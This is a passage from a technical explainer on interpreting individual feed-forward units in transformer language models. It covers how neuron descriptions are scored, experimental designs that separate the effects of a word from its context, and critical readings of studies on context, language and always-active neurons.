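|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL | all | 0.15 |
| Choi and colleagues, automated | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 at random | 0.61 (0.38 with another simulator) |
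| Choi and colleagues, by hand | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | the same 100 | 0.55 (0.34 with another simulator) |
| *NeuronScope* | Llama-3.1-8B | 200 per layer in four layers | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| *NeuronScope* | Gemma-2-2B | 200 per layer in four layers | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| *NeuronScope* | Qwen3-4B | 200 per layer in four layers | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The automated descriptions do at least as well as the handwritten ones, but neither kind is close to complete. At a correlation of 0.61, the predictions account for 37% of the variance in the activations, and at 0.38 they account for 14%. These figures differ only because the simulators differ, so the score measures the simulator as well as the description. The higher figure comes from a model that Choi and colleagues trained on descriptions of the same style. They warn that such a simulator may pick up links between wording and activations that a human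 reader wouldn't. The lower figure comes from a larger model that worked only from written instructions.

The choice of excerpts makes the scores higher than they would be on running text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a unit behaves this way, "stop" makes up 1 token in 10,000, and 5% of its occurrences follow one of those two words. On running text, the description "active on the word *stop*" has a correlation of only about 0.22 with the unit, because it is wrong at 19 of every 20 occurrences. But in the 20 most activating excerpts, nearly every "stop" follows "don't" or "won't". The five random excerpts contain fewer than 500 tokens, so there is a 95% chance that "stop" doesn't occur in them. If it doesn't, the same description scores close to 1.

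Choi and colleagues included the random excerpts to penalize broad descriptions. Five excerpts are enough to expose a description as broad as "any noun", but too few to expose one that names a rare word and omits a condition the unit also needs to respond. Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed this weakness in tests that doubled the number of cases a correct label covers. Correlation over all inputs fell for 99.9% of units, but when half of the inputs were drawn from the most activating ones and half at random, it fell for only 60%.

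Weaker activations pose a separate problem when tracking prefixes. Each unit's description is based on its very highest activations, but the unit that ranks first at "The river bank" may be well below its own maximum there. Choi and colleagues observed that units with a strong influence on a particular output often had activations below that top range, so their descriptions might not apply. For instance, some units with descriptions about the Bible were active on unrelated texts.

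In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) give each unit several descriptions to try to capture more of its behaviour. GPT-4o writes a broad account of the unit's top examples and splits it into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o rewrites each group's description up to five times based on its simulation score. Rewriting raised scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in most cases. Units in Llama-3.1-8B ended up with about five descriptions each, and those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B with a little over two.

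The scores aren't comparable with the 0.61, because Liu and colleagues studied only the 200 most frequently active units in each layer. The number of descriptions also doesn't equal the number of unrelated things a unit responds to, because the grouping compares the wording of the conditions. For example, unit 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B has six descriptions. One concerns the "#" that starts a comment in Python, another concerns the first character of a line that begins a comment, and two others concern faulty and unfinished code.

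For unit 12085 in the same layer, Choi and colleagues' method produces a description about the names of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Pullman and Rolla. *NeuronScope* offers three alternatives: the token "Rolla" in any text, towns known for a particular institution or event, and any town in the world. Each is broader than the last, and all three fit an excerpt about the university in Rolla. To decide between them, one can count how often the unit is active on "Rolla", on other university towns and on towns in general, and how many of its active tokens fall in each group.

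## Separating the effect of a word from the effect of its context

Extending "The river" to "The river bank" changes the current token, the text before it and the position at the same time, as does adding any further token. Separating their effects requires texts written so that only one of the three changes.

### A two-by-two comparison

The smallest such design crosses two words with two contexts. Here are the activations of three invented units at the last token of four phrases:

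| Unit | river bank | river branch | savings bank | savings branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |

With only "river bank" to go on, D and E would both look like units for that phrase. With only "savings bank", D and F would be indistinguishable. The four phrases together give three numbers for each unit:

word effect = ½ [(river bank − river branch) + (savings bank − savings branch)]

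context effect = ½ [(river bank − savings bank) + (river branch − savings branch)]

interaction = (river bank − river branch) − (savings bank − savings branch)

| Unit | Word effect | Context effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| F | 1.9 | −1.9 | −3.8 |

D responds to the word regardless of context, like a token detector, while E responds only to the context. F responds to "bank" only after "savings", so its two average effects are misleading. Its word effect of 1.9 suggests that "bank" raises its activation by about 2, but the actual difference between "bank" and "branch" is 0 after "river" and 3.8 after "savings". It is therefore best to check the interaction first and report all four values if it is large.

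A unit's rectifier can produce an interaction on its own. Suppose the input to a plain unit with a rectifier is −4, plus 4 if the word is "bank", plus 4 if the context is "savings". The inputs for the four phrases are 0, −4, 4 and 0, which have no interaction. The rectifier turns them into 0, 0, 4 and 0, which is almost the same as F. Repeating the calculation on m · w, the value before the nonlinearity, shows whether the interaction arises in the unit or in an earlier part of the model. A gated unit can also produce an interaction by multiplying its two branches, if one depends on the word and the other on the context.

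With only two words and two contexts, a context effect of 2.5 could reflect something other than topic, because "river" and "savings" differ in many other ways (one is singular and the other plural, for example). Using twenty words and twenty contexts makes these other differences less likely to matter. The same arithmetic then divides the variance of the unit's activation into parts due to the word, the context and their combination. For the four phrases above, D's variance is all due to the word and E's is all due to the context, while F's splits equally among the three parts.

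### Holding position and distance fixed

With "The" in front, the test word is the third token in all four phrases, provided that "river" and "savings" are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. If the tokenizer splits "savings" in two, the test word moves to the fourth position in half of the phrases, and the context effect then includes an effect of position. For phrases from real texts, taking the same number of tokens before each occurrence of the word keeps its position constant.

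To test whether position causes the three effects, a researcher can put the same opening sentence before all four phrases and vary its length. If the effects barely change, position isn't the cause. The opening should be ordinary text unrelated to rivers or money.

Distance is a separate matter. A unit that responds whenever the previous token is "river" has the same four activations as a unit that responds to the subject of rivers. Moving the context word further back separates the two:

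- The report on the river mentioned the bank
- The report on the savings mentioned the bank
- The report on the river mentioned the branch
- The report on the savings mentioned the branch

The previous token is now "the" in every case, so a unit that responds to the previous token no longer shows a context effect. A unit that tracks the subject should still show one.

Some models have neurons that can be used to check the whole procedure. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that attention and the feed-forward layer work in parallel in Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. The feed-forward units of the first layer therefore get their input before any attention has taken place, so their activations depend only on the current token. If these units show a context effect larger than rounding error, there is a mistake in the recording or in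 the test phrases.

### Last words and topics at different depths

Geva and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find out which units respond to the last word of a prefix and which respond to its topic. They describe a feed-forward layer as a memory. A unit's input weights are a key that matches a pattern in the prefix, and its output vector is a value that holds information about the words likely to come next. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 units and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

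The researchers picked 10 units at random from each layer, 160 in all, and computed each unit's activation at every prefix of every sentence in the training data. Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 prefixes that activated each unit most. They had to identify patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, describe them, and classify each one as shallow, such as a recurring phrase, or semantic, such as a recurring topic.

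The students found at least one pattern for every unit and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of these patterns. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow, and the prefixes often ended in the same word. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16.

| Layer | Unit | Pattern | One of its top prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 449 | ends with "substitutes" | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
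| 6 | 2546 | military, and ends with "base" or "bases" | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 10 | 2997 | something is part of something else | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 13 | 2989 | ends inside a range of times | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| 16 | 1935 | television shows | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

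Unit 449 resembles D, unit 1935 resembles E, and unit 2546 seems to need both a word and a subject, as F does. But high activations alone can't confirm this. For example, unit 2546 might also be active on "base" in a sentence about chemistry, but not strongly enough for that sentence to be among its top 25 prefixes.

The standard of three prefixes out of 25 is also rather lenient. Geva and colleagues argue that three matches would be unlikely in random sentences. That is true of a rare word like "substitutes", but a token that makes up 5% of text would end at least three of 25 random prefixes 13% of the time. A reader could also notice any of several patterns, which makes chance matches more likely. Only one person read each unit's prefixes, so we don't know how well two readers would agree.

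In a second experiment, Geva and colleagues took the 50 prefixes that most activated each of 1,600 units (100 per layer) and deleted the first token, the last token or a random one. Deleting the last token generally changed the activation more than deleting the first. Deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which supports the students' labels.

Deletion, however, mixes the three factors. Without its last word, "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" ends in "Australian", so the unit's activation now comes from a different token, with a shorter context and one position earlier. Deleting the first token moves every remaining token to an earlier position and puts a different one in the first position, which is atypical. Replacing "base" with another noun would have changed only the word, and replacing "Aircraft" would have changed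 only the context. Starting from the highest activations in the whole training set also makes nearly any edit look important, because those activations can hardly go any higher.

In late layers, an apparent effect of context can be an effect of the model's prediction of the next word. Geva and colleagues compared the token that each unit's output vector promotes most with the word that followed the prefix that activated the unit most. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token chosen at random. Unit 222 in layer 15 promotes "each", and 68% of its top 50 prefixes came just before that word, as in "But when bees and wasps resemble". The texts that activate such a unit may have little in common except the word that comes next.

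### How attention brings context to a unit

Earlier text reaches a feed-forward unit only through attention. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) worked out how this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The first layer is the easiest to study because its input contains only token and position vectors.

For a head at the current position, the attention weight of an earlier token is approximately

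weight(i) = position(i) × content(i) / D

The position factor is the weight the head would give to place i if all the tokens were identical. The content factor depends on which token is there. D is the sum, over the whole prefix, of the position factor times the content factor, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to 1. The formula misplaces about 5% of a head's attention because the model rescales the sum of the token and position vectors, so the two don't separate perfectly.

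D is the obstacle to any simple account. It depends on every token in the text, so the influence of "colour" on a unit depends on all the other words too. But some heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text and have only a weak preference for particular tokens. For them, D is an average over many tokens, and like most such averages it varies little from one text to the next. Gibson used six heads of this kind. If D is constant, each earlier token adds a fixed amount to the unit's input, multiplied by a factor for its distance:

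context input to the unit ≈ Σ position(i) × contribution(token i)

Suppose ten earlier tokens have a position factor of 0.1 each. If "colour" and "centre" contribute 5 each, "program" contributes −4 and the other seven contribute nothing, the context adds 0.1 × (5 + 5 − 4) = 0.6 to the unit's input. The order of the ten tokens does not affect this sum. The rest of the unit's input comes from the current token, its position and the other six heads.

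The search for context units then takes five steps:

1. Fix the current token as " the" and its position as the middle of the model's 1,024-token window.
2. Run the model once on an ordinary "calibration text" to obtain D for each of the six heads.
3. Use the model's weights to calculate the contribution of every token in the vocabulary to every first-layer unit.
4. Keep the units for which the 20th-largest contribution, ignoring sign, is above a threshold. Gibson set the threshold to keep at least 100 units.
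5. Read the tokens with the most positive and most negative contributions.

Unit 704 is Gibson's main example. The tokens that raise its input most include "British", "£", "favour", "centre" and "behaviour". Those that lower it most include "favor", "center", "Texas", "baseball" and "mom". The unit separates Commonwealth English from American English and is active on the former. It was not active on the calibration text, so a search for active units in that text would have missed it. Other units respond to astronomy, religion and computer code.

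To test the approximation, Gibson compared it with the six heads' actual contribution in 1,000 random web texts, always with " the" as the current token. The median correlation for the selected units was 0.95, and the approximation left about 14% of the variance unexplained. It was less accurate on unusual texts such as the Bible. Three of the six heads attend more to very common words such as "the" and "of", to varying degrees, and the Bible has an unusual share of these words, so the method consistently underestimated the context's contribution to the religion unit there. A calibration text from the same domain should reduce such errors.

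Gibson measured only one part of the two-by-two design, the effect of context for a single word. The results show what the earlier text adds to unit 704 at " the", but not whether the unit is also active at "bank" or "branch" in a British newspaper. The accuracy test also covers only the six heads' contribution to the unit's input, not its final activation. The method doesn't yet extend to Llama, Qwen or Pythia, because their rotary embeddings can make a head's preference for one token over another depend on where the tokens are.

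### Units for a language or a kind of text

Unit 704 was identified from the weights, but researchers usually find context units by running a model on labelled text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did this in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each unit's activation over a whole text and measured how well this average predicted the text's label. The labels included the language of speeches in the European Parliament, the programming language of source files and the type of document.

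French texts contain many nouns, so a unit that responds only to French nouns can look like one that responds to French in general when its activation is averaged over a text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also recorded the activations of the best units at every token. They found units that were active on nearly all tokens of French text, of code in the programming language Go, or of documents from the US patent office, and on few tokens elsewhere.

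Gurnee and colleagues then compared the same token across contexts to see how context changes a unit's activation on it. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but unit 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B is active on it only in Go. They suggest that such units help the model distinguish different uses of a token. Switching off the French unit in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French text by 8% on average and had almost no effect on other text. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many units, switching off one unit raised the error by only 0.2%.

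The labels are approximate. The French unit is also active on French names in text that isn't French, and many of the code units are inactive in code comments, which are written in ordinary language. Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is hard to prove a unit responds only to what its label describes. A rare second trigger hardly affects any average, so finding one requires checking the highest activations in texts where the unit should be inactive.

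*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studied one language unit in more depth, unit 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M. A single threshold on its activation separated tokens from German and English speeches with an F1 of 0.97. This is impressive for one number at one token, although the test set was half German. The test set also included no third language, so the score doesn't show whether the unit is also active on Dutch.

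Fixing the unit at its average activation on English text raised prediction error on German text by more than 10%. Part of the effect was direct, because the unit's output vector makes common German tokens more likely. The rest came through later layers, which use the unit's output as a signal that the text is German.

The unit tracked German long before the model relied on it. Its F1 had reached 0.9 by the 13th training checkpoint, yet holding its activation fixed raised the error by only 0.4% at the 20th checkpoint, compared with over 10% at the 100th. Quirke and colleagues also found 229 units that separated German from English with an F1 above 0.85 at some point in training. Most of them soon stopped doing so, and most never noticeably affected the error. A clear effect of context on a unit's activation therefore doesn't establish that the model uses the unit.

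### One word in one context

Some words need a unit like F. "Die" is a verb in English and an article in German, but the model starts with the same vector in both cases. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, describe a family of units that are all active on the token "die", each in a different language. (They worked with a nonlinearity designed to make units easier to interpret, so such clean cases may be less common in other models.)

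Both shortcuts fail for a unit that is active only on the German "die". The unit would look like a token detector if tested only on German text, and like a German detector if tested only on "die" in German and English. Adding a second word from each language, such as "und" for German, shows that the unit is active only when both the word and the language match.

The German unit in Pythia 70M helps explain how such combinations arise. Quirke and colleagues collected 189 German sequences of three tokens and placed each after 20 randomly chosen common German tokens. Fixing this unit, number 669, at its average activation on English text more than doubled the model's error on these sequences. Later layers detect the sequence and predict its continuation, but only if the German unit is active. The researchers chose sequences that depended strongly on the unit, so the result doesn't apply to German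 phrases in general. They also note that the responses to sequences don't correspond to single units.

Compound words are a harder test. In "social security", each word means something different from what it means alone. For 21 such compounds, Gurnee and colleagues looked for units that were active on the complete compound but not when either word appeared with a different partner. They found many that separated these cases almost perfectly. In a larger body of text, however, the same units were also active on many unrelated phrases. One unit in Pythia 70M responds to the second word of "prime factors" and to "International Coven", apparently the start of a longer name.

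A unit can pass the two-by-two test and still be polysemantic, because the test shows only what distinguishes its four cells, not how the unit responds to other phrases. Gurnee and colleagues could still identify "social security" by adding the activations of three units, because the units' unrelated triggers differed.

### How far back a response reaches

The direct way to find out how much earlier text matters is to change one earlier word and see how a unit's later activations change. Researchers first mapped the influence of earlier text in recurrent networks. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) mapped it for every unit in a long short-term memory network by either replacing the earlier text with other meaningful text or shuffling its words. Shuffling helps to separate the effect of sentence structure from that of vocabulary, because it destroys the structure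 but keeps the same words. A unit like Gibson's 704 should hardly react to shuffling.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured the reach of units in GPT-2 small and the first LLaMA. They ran each text twice, with one word swapped for another that was plausible in the same place, and computed

θ(Δ) = average of abs(a(k + Δ) − a*(k + Δ))

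where k is the position of the swapped word, a and a* are the unit's activations in the two versions, and Δ is the distance from the swap. The average is over many texts and swaps. At Δ = 0 the formula measures the effect of the current word, and at larger distances it measures the effect of one earlier word while the current word and the position stay the same. Dividing θ(Δ) by θ(0) expresses the influence of an earlier word as a share of the influence of the current one.

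The share was always highest at distance 0. Across the layers it closely followed a mixture of two curves:

θ(Δ) / θ(0) ≈ c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

The constants a, b and c are fitted to each unit. The second curve falls off quickly. For the typical unit in layer 2 of GPT-2 small, b was about 4.4, so this part of the influence falls to 1% of its original strength one position after the swap. In layer 6, b was about 0.7, so about half remains at the same position. The first curve has a long tail, and its constant a fell from about 1.0 in layer 3 to 0.5 in layer 12. Ten positions after the swap, this part has 9% of its original strength in layer 3 and 29% in layer 12. The first curve's share of the mixture, c, also grew with depth, from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11.

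So the current word matters more than any one earlier word, even in late layers, but the earlier words together may matter more than the current one. With c at 0.27 and a at 0.5, the influences of 599 earlier words add up to roughly 12 times that of the current word. This comparison is rough because changes to several words at once can cancel out.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined 12-word sentences without punctuation or capitals and found that in late layers, a word's influence dropped at the end of its sentence, while in early layers it depended only on distance. The drop also appeared in LLaMA and at sentence boundaries in natural paragraphs, where it was somewhat weaker. In an untrained GPT-2, every earlier word had about the same influence regardless of distance, so the pattern comes from training.

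The paper doesn't specify that its units are feed-forward units, so its exact constants may not apply to feed-forward units, but its procedure does and requires no knowledge of the model's design. For the river sentences, the procedure suggests putting the context word in the same sentence as the test word. If the context word is in the previous sentence, a late unit may show a weaker context effect only because of the sentence boundary.

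Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, also found that boundaries matter in whole models. They compared a model's prediction of a word from the full text with its prediction from a window of only the nearest words. The difference shrank as the window grew, and it dropped sharply when the window reached the start of the sentence. They found that sentence boundaries also strongly affect how people use context.

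### The same token in different texts

The two-by-two design also works for whole top-k sets. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them at each token. The selected experts form a top-k set that the model computes as part of its normal operation.

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, recorded these selections in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers and selects 8 of 256 experts in each. They had the model write a sorting function in C again and again from the same prompt and obtained 851 complete programs. They grouped the programs that a compiler translated into identical machine instructions. Programs in the same group differed almost only in comments and blank lines. They then lined up matching places in pairs of programs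 and measured the overlap of the selected experts, averaged over the layers:

| | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | 0.649 | 0.179 |
| Different groups | 0.483 | 0.175 |

Hayashi and colleagues highlight the contrast between overlaps of 0.649 and 0.175, but those two cells differ in both token and group, so it is more informative to compare cells that differ in only one. Changing the token lowers the overlap by 0.47 within a group and by 0.31 between groups. Changing the group lowers it by 0.17 when the token is the same, and hardly at all when it isn't. Two places with the same token share about five or six of their eight experts, while those with different tokens share two or three.

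By these figures, the current token matters much more than the context, which is the opposite of what activation inertia would predict. But the contexts were very similar, because all the programs had the same prompt and the largest groups shared most of their code. Unrelated texts would probably lower the same-token figure further.

The balance between the effects of token and context changes with depth. Within a group, overlap for the same token falls from 0.83 in the first layer to about 0.6 in the middle layers, while overlap for different tokens rises from 0.09 to 0.22. An earlier study of the OpenMoE model concluded that routing doesn't depend on context, which Hayashi and colleagues attribute to the study looking at only one layer. Their statement that context dominates in the middle layers overstates its effect, since overlap is much higher for the same token than for different tokens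 in every layer they report.

They also attribute the overlap for different tokens to the shared prompt, because this overlap is 11 times the random level of 0.016. Random selection is too low a baseline here, as it is for units, because some experts are selected often in general. In layer 14, one expert was in the set at 67% of all tokens. Separating this effect from the prompt's influence would require programs written from other prompts.

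Better evidence for context comes from 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to one token and then diverged. Just after the split, the overlap in selected experts was 0.58 at places with the same token and 0.26 at places with different tokens. After 200 more tokens, it had fallen to 0.29 and 0.09. Experts that are popular in general would add the same overlap at both distances, so the fall suggests that the diverging text affected the selection, although the kinds of token compared may also have changed.

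The study covers one programming task and one model, and an expert contains many units. In such a model, a unit has an activation only at tokens for which the router selects its expert. If a unit has no value after "river" and a high one after "savings", the difference may come from the routing rather than the unit's own response.

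## When the same unit is at the top for different prefixes

Suppose one unit ranks first in its layer at "The river", "The river bank" and "The river bank path". A transformer unit doesn't carry its activation forward, so something must have made its input favourable at each of the three tokens. There are at least six possible reasons:

- The unit has a high baseline, like the invented unit A. In that case it ranks just as high in recipes and court reports.
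- It responds to the first token or to an early position. Other words in the same positions then activate it too, but the same words later in a text do not. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 units in GPT-2 that respond to the start of a text.
- It tracks a topic or language that all three prefixes share. It is then high at nearly every token of such texts, even at "the". GPT-2 medium has a unit like this for medical writing.
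- It responds to a property of the words themselves. All three prefixes end in a singular noun, for example. The unit is then high at singular nouns in any text and low at the other words around them.
- It helps to predict a word that is likely at all three points, such as "was". It is then high wherever "was" is likely to come next, whatever the subject.
- It has several unrelated triggers. It might respond to bodies of water and also to file paths on a computer, so that "river" and "path" activate it for different reasons. Its highest examples then fall into groups with nothing in common.

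### Five tests, from cheap to expensive

The tests in the table below are ordered from left to right by increasing effort. "Stays" means the unit keeps its high rank, and "drops" means it loses that rank.

| Explanation | Subtract the baseline | Try unrelated texts | Put filler in front | Change the topic, keep the grammar | Change the likely next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High baseline | drops | stays | stays | stays | stays |
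| First token or position | stays | stays at the same positions | drops | stays | stays |
| Topic | stays | drops | stays | drops | stays |
| Property of the words | stays | drops | stays | stays | stays |
| Expected next word | stays | drops | stays | may drop | drops |
| Several triggers | stays | drops | stays | drops at some words | stays |

Subtracting the baseline requires no new runs if the averages and standard deviations are already stored. Trying unrelated texts takes one run over a few hundred of them, and also shows how surprising the original observation was. If a unit is in the top ten at 60% of all prefixes, it will be in the top ten at all three prefixes from separate texts 22% of the time by chance. If the rate is 2%, the chance is 8 in a million. Three prefixes of the same sentence are weaker evidence than three separate texts, because they share most of their words.

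Filler before the sentence moves it to a later position, but also gives attention more preceding tokens to average over, which can lower the activation of a unit that tracks a topic. Comparing filler about rivers with equally long filler about another topic separates the two effects. A position unit's activation falls after both, while a topic unit's should fall only after the unrelated filler.

Replacing "The river bank path" with a phrase of the same form and number of tokens, such as "The piano exam room", changes the topic. A unit that responds to English text will stay active after this change, so testing for language requires a translation. A drop in activation could mean that the unit responds to the subject of rivers or just to the word "river". Crossing words with contexts, as in the two-by-two design, distinguishes these two cases.

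Changing the likely next word is hardest, because the subject and the last word have to stay the same. "The fishermen sat on the river" makes "bank" likely, and "The fishermen looked at the river" makes it much less likely. "He put his savings in the" makes "bank" likely again, with a different subject and last word. A unit that is highly active at the end of the first and third prefixes but not the second is probably following the prediction. The model's probabilities should confirm that "bank" is as likely or unlikely as intended.

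If several triggers activate the unit, these tests only give mixed results. The next step is to collect high activations from varied texts, group them, and test each group as a separate claim. Liu and colleagues automate a version of this by generating multiple descriptions for each unit.

### Units that are active on most tokens

An always-active unit is active on most tokens of most texts. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often each unit in GPT-2 and Pythia has an activation above zero. Almost all of the most frequently active units have an output vector that points nearly opposite to their input weights, so when one is active, it subtracts some of the component that activated it from the residual stream. Most of these units are in the first quarter of the layers, and they rarely have a counterpart in other copies of the model. Gurnee and colleagues list the pattern among the results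 they can't fully explain.

A unit with a high baseline can still be useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied a related phenomenon, "outlier dimensions" that have extreme values on a wide range of inputs. In five of the eight models tested, these dimensions raise the probability of frequent words regardless of context. They aren't feed-forward units, but a feed-forward unit that is active everywhere could plausibly have a similar effect.

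Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, gives an unusually detailed account of always-active units. This preprint from April 2026 examines the last layer of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 units, on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh singles out seven "consensus neurons". Six of them are active on 81% to 91% of the tokens and the seventh on 79%. He assigns each a linguistic role:

| Unit | Active | Role | Evidence |
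|---|---|---|---|
| 2928 | 91.4% | sequential structure | active on ordinal numbers, lists and parallel phrases |
| 2 | 88.4% | continuing a clause | active on "and", "but" and "also" inside a clause, silent at its boundaries |
| 2460 | 86.0% | relations between phrases | active on "an", "into" and "per"; rarely on "According to" (3.3%) |
| 1245 | 85.5% | argument structure | active on "leadership", "validity" and "one of the" |
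| 2361 | 84.1% | elaboration | active on "that", "while" and "neither"; less often on "There" and "United" |
| 1831 | 81.0% | coherence of the discourse | active on phrases that continue a topic |
| 2600 | 79.2% | concrete reference | active on "$", dates and names; rarely on "natural" (1.8%) or "social" (3.1%) |

An eighth unit, 2123, tends to be strongly active when most of the seven are not. Balogh calls it an exception indicator. In his account, the seven units indicate that the text is normal in various respects, and 2123 becomes active when it isn't. He describes 2123 as a readout of this state rather than its cause, because removing it barely changes the model's predictions.

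A unit can be active without ranking at the top. Unit 2928 has the highest average activation of the seven, at 0.79, but in a layer of this size other units could easily exceed that at any given token. Some of the seven recur at the top of a different ranking, though. Balogh used integrated gradients to rank the layer's units by their estimated effect on the answers to 20 factual prompts. Eight units, including 2, 2460 and 2600, each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, with answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". A unit chosen at random would appear there for about 0.13 prompts on average. Switching off each prompt's top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, so a high place in this ranking didn't mean that a unit supported the answer.

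### The evidence for the seven roles

The threshold for "active" affects all of these figures. In the April preprint, Balogh counts a unit as active when its activation is above 0.1 or below −0.1. GPT-2's nonlinearity dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25 count as active, although the output there is never below −0.17. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), an earlier preprint on the same seven units, counted only positive activations. By that measure, the units were active on an average of 74.5% of tokens, compared with 85% in the April preprint, and exceeded 1.0 on only 23.4%.

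There is reasonable evidence that the seven units belong together. If they were independent, we would expect, from their individual rates, all seven to be inactive at fewer than one of the 204,800 tokens in one of the April experiments. They were all inactive at 206. They were all active at 38% of tokens, compared with an expected 32%. In the March preprint, unit 2123 was active 94.7% of the time when none of the seven were active and 0.5% of the time when all of them were, a range of 94.2 percentage points. The preprint's first control repeated the measurement with 1,000 random choices of seven frequently active units and one rarely active unit, and the widest range was 53.5 points. In its second control, an untrained GPT-2, 2123 was active equally often however many of the seven were active.

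(The preprint also describes 2123 as "93–98% mutually exclusive" with each of the seven, which sounds more impressive than it is. The figure is one minus the overlap of the tokens on which the two units are active. Unit 2123 is active on 11.3% of tokens and unit 2 on 78.3%, so they would be 89% exclusive by this measure even if they were independent.)

The names of the individual roles have much less support, because they come from lists of words. A unit that is active on 79% of all tokens will be active on most dates whatever it responds to, so its activity on dates is weak evidence for "concrete reference". Its near-silence on "natural" and "social" is stronger evidence. For a unit this active, describing the minority of tokens on which it is silent would probably be more informative than listing those on which it is active.

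The roles also changed between the two preprints. In March, unit 2 had the label "general punctuation" and unit 2460 had "content words", though Balogh warned that he had not validated these labels independently. In April, the evidence for 2460 included "an", "into" and "per", which are function words.

The preprints even differ on what it means when all seven are inactive. In the March preprint, such tokens were function words like "a" and "the", after which the model predicted the next word very well, with a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 39.5 where all seven were active. In the April preprint, 27% of such tokens were paragraph breaks and rare word fragments. The model was also least certain where all seven were inactive, giving its top prediction an average probability of 0.057 before the last feed-forward layer, compared with 0.249 where all seven were active. The preprints' different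 thresholds for "active" may explain the reversal, but then the interpretation of the group depends on the threshold chosen.

The April preprint also claims that the layer does harm where most of the seven agree, because it lowers the average probability of the correct next word by 0.020 when all seven are active. In March, however, removing the layer at such tokens raised perplexity by 10.1%, so the layer helped by that measure. Both results can be true, which makes "harmful" too strong a word. Suppose the layer lowers the probability of one correct word from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises that of another from 0.01 to 0.05. The average falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but perplexity improves because it depends on logarithms, so the fivefold increase outweighs the much smaller relative drop.

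Both preprints study one small model from 2019 on one kind of text, and neither removes the seven units on their own. The March preprint also tests units with the same numbers in GPT-2 medium and large and does not find the pattern. Unit numbers are arbitrary in each model, so this is weak evidence about whether the larger models have similar units. For now, the seven roles are best treated as hypotheses, which anyone could test in GPT-2 small on dialogue or code.

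### Two unrelated features in one unit

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated kinds of input. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping patterns of activation. The table below shows a layer with only two units, G and H, that handles three subjects. The last three columns show what the layer adds to the scores of three possible next words.

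| Subject of the text | G | H | "bank" | "board" | "return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rivers | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| chess | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5.25 | 3 |
| tax | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| rivers and tax together | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Each point of activation in G adds 1 to "bank" and 0.75 to "board". Each point in H adds 0.75 to "board" and 1 to "return". With two units, the layer promotes the right word for all three subjects: "bank" for rivers, "board" for chess and "return" for tax. The drawback is that G responds to two unrelated subjects, rivers and chess.

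In the last row, a text about taxes on river traffic activates both units, and the layer wrongly promotes "board" as if the text were about chess. If such texts are rare, the occasional mistake hurts the model's predictions less than not representing one of the subjects would. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, cite limited capacity as one cause of polysemantic units, but also mention work in which these units form even in networks with spare capacity. The random weights at the start of training can place a unit close to two unrelated features, and the unit may then keep responding to both.

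G would rank first at every prefix of a story that moves from a river to a game of chess. Someone who labeled it from the first half alone would call it a river unit and, seeing it stay first during the game, might conclude that the model was still "thinking about" the river. Apparent duplicates can mislead in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some near-duplicates among universal units may share a frequent trigger but differ in their rarer ones.

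### The same activation with a different output

G ranks first for both rivers and chess with an activation of 4, so it adds exactly the same vector to the stream each time. The layer's total output differs because H is active for only one of them.

The unit's importance can also differ, even when its activation is the same. Without G, the layer would add nothing to any of the three words in the river text, so the preference for "bank" would disappear. In the chess text without G, H would still add 2.25 to "board" and 3 to "return", so the preferred word would change from "board" to "return".

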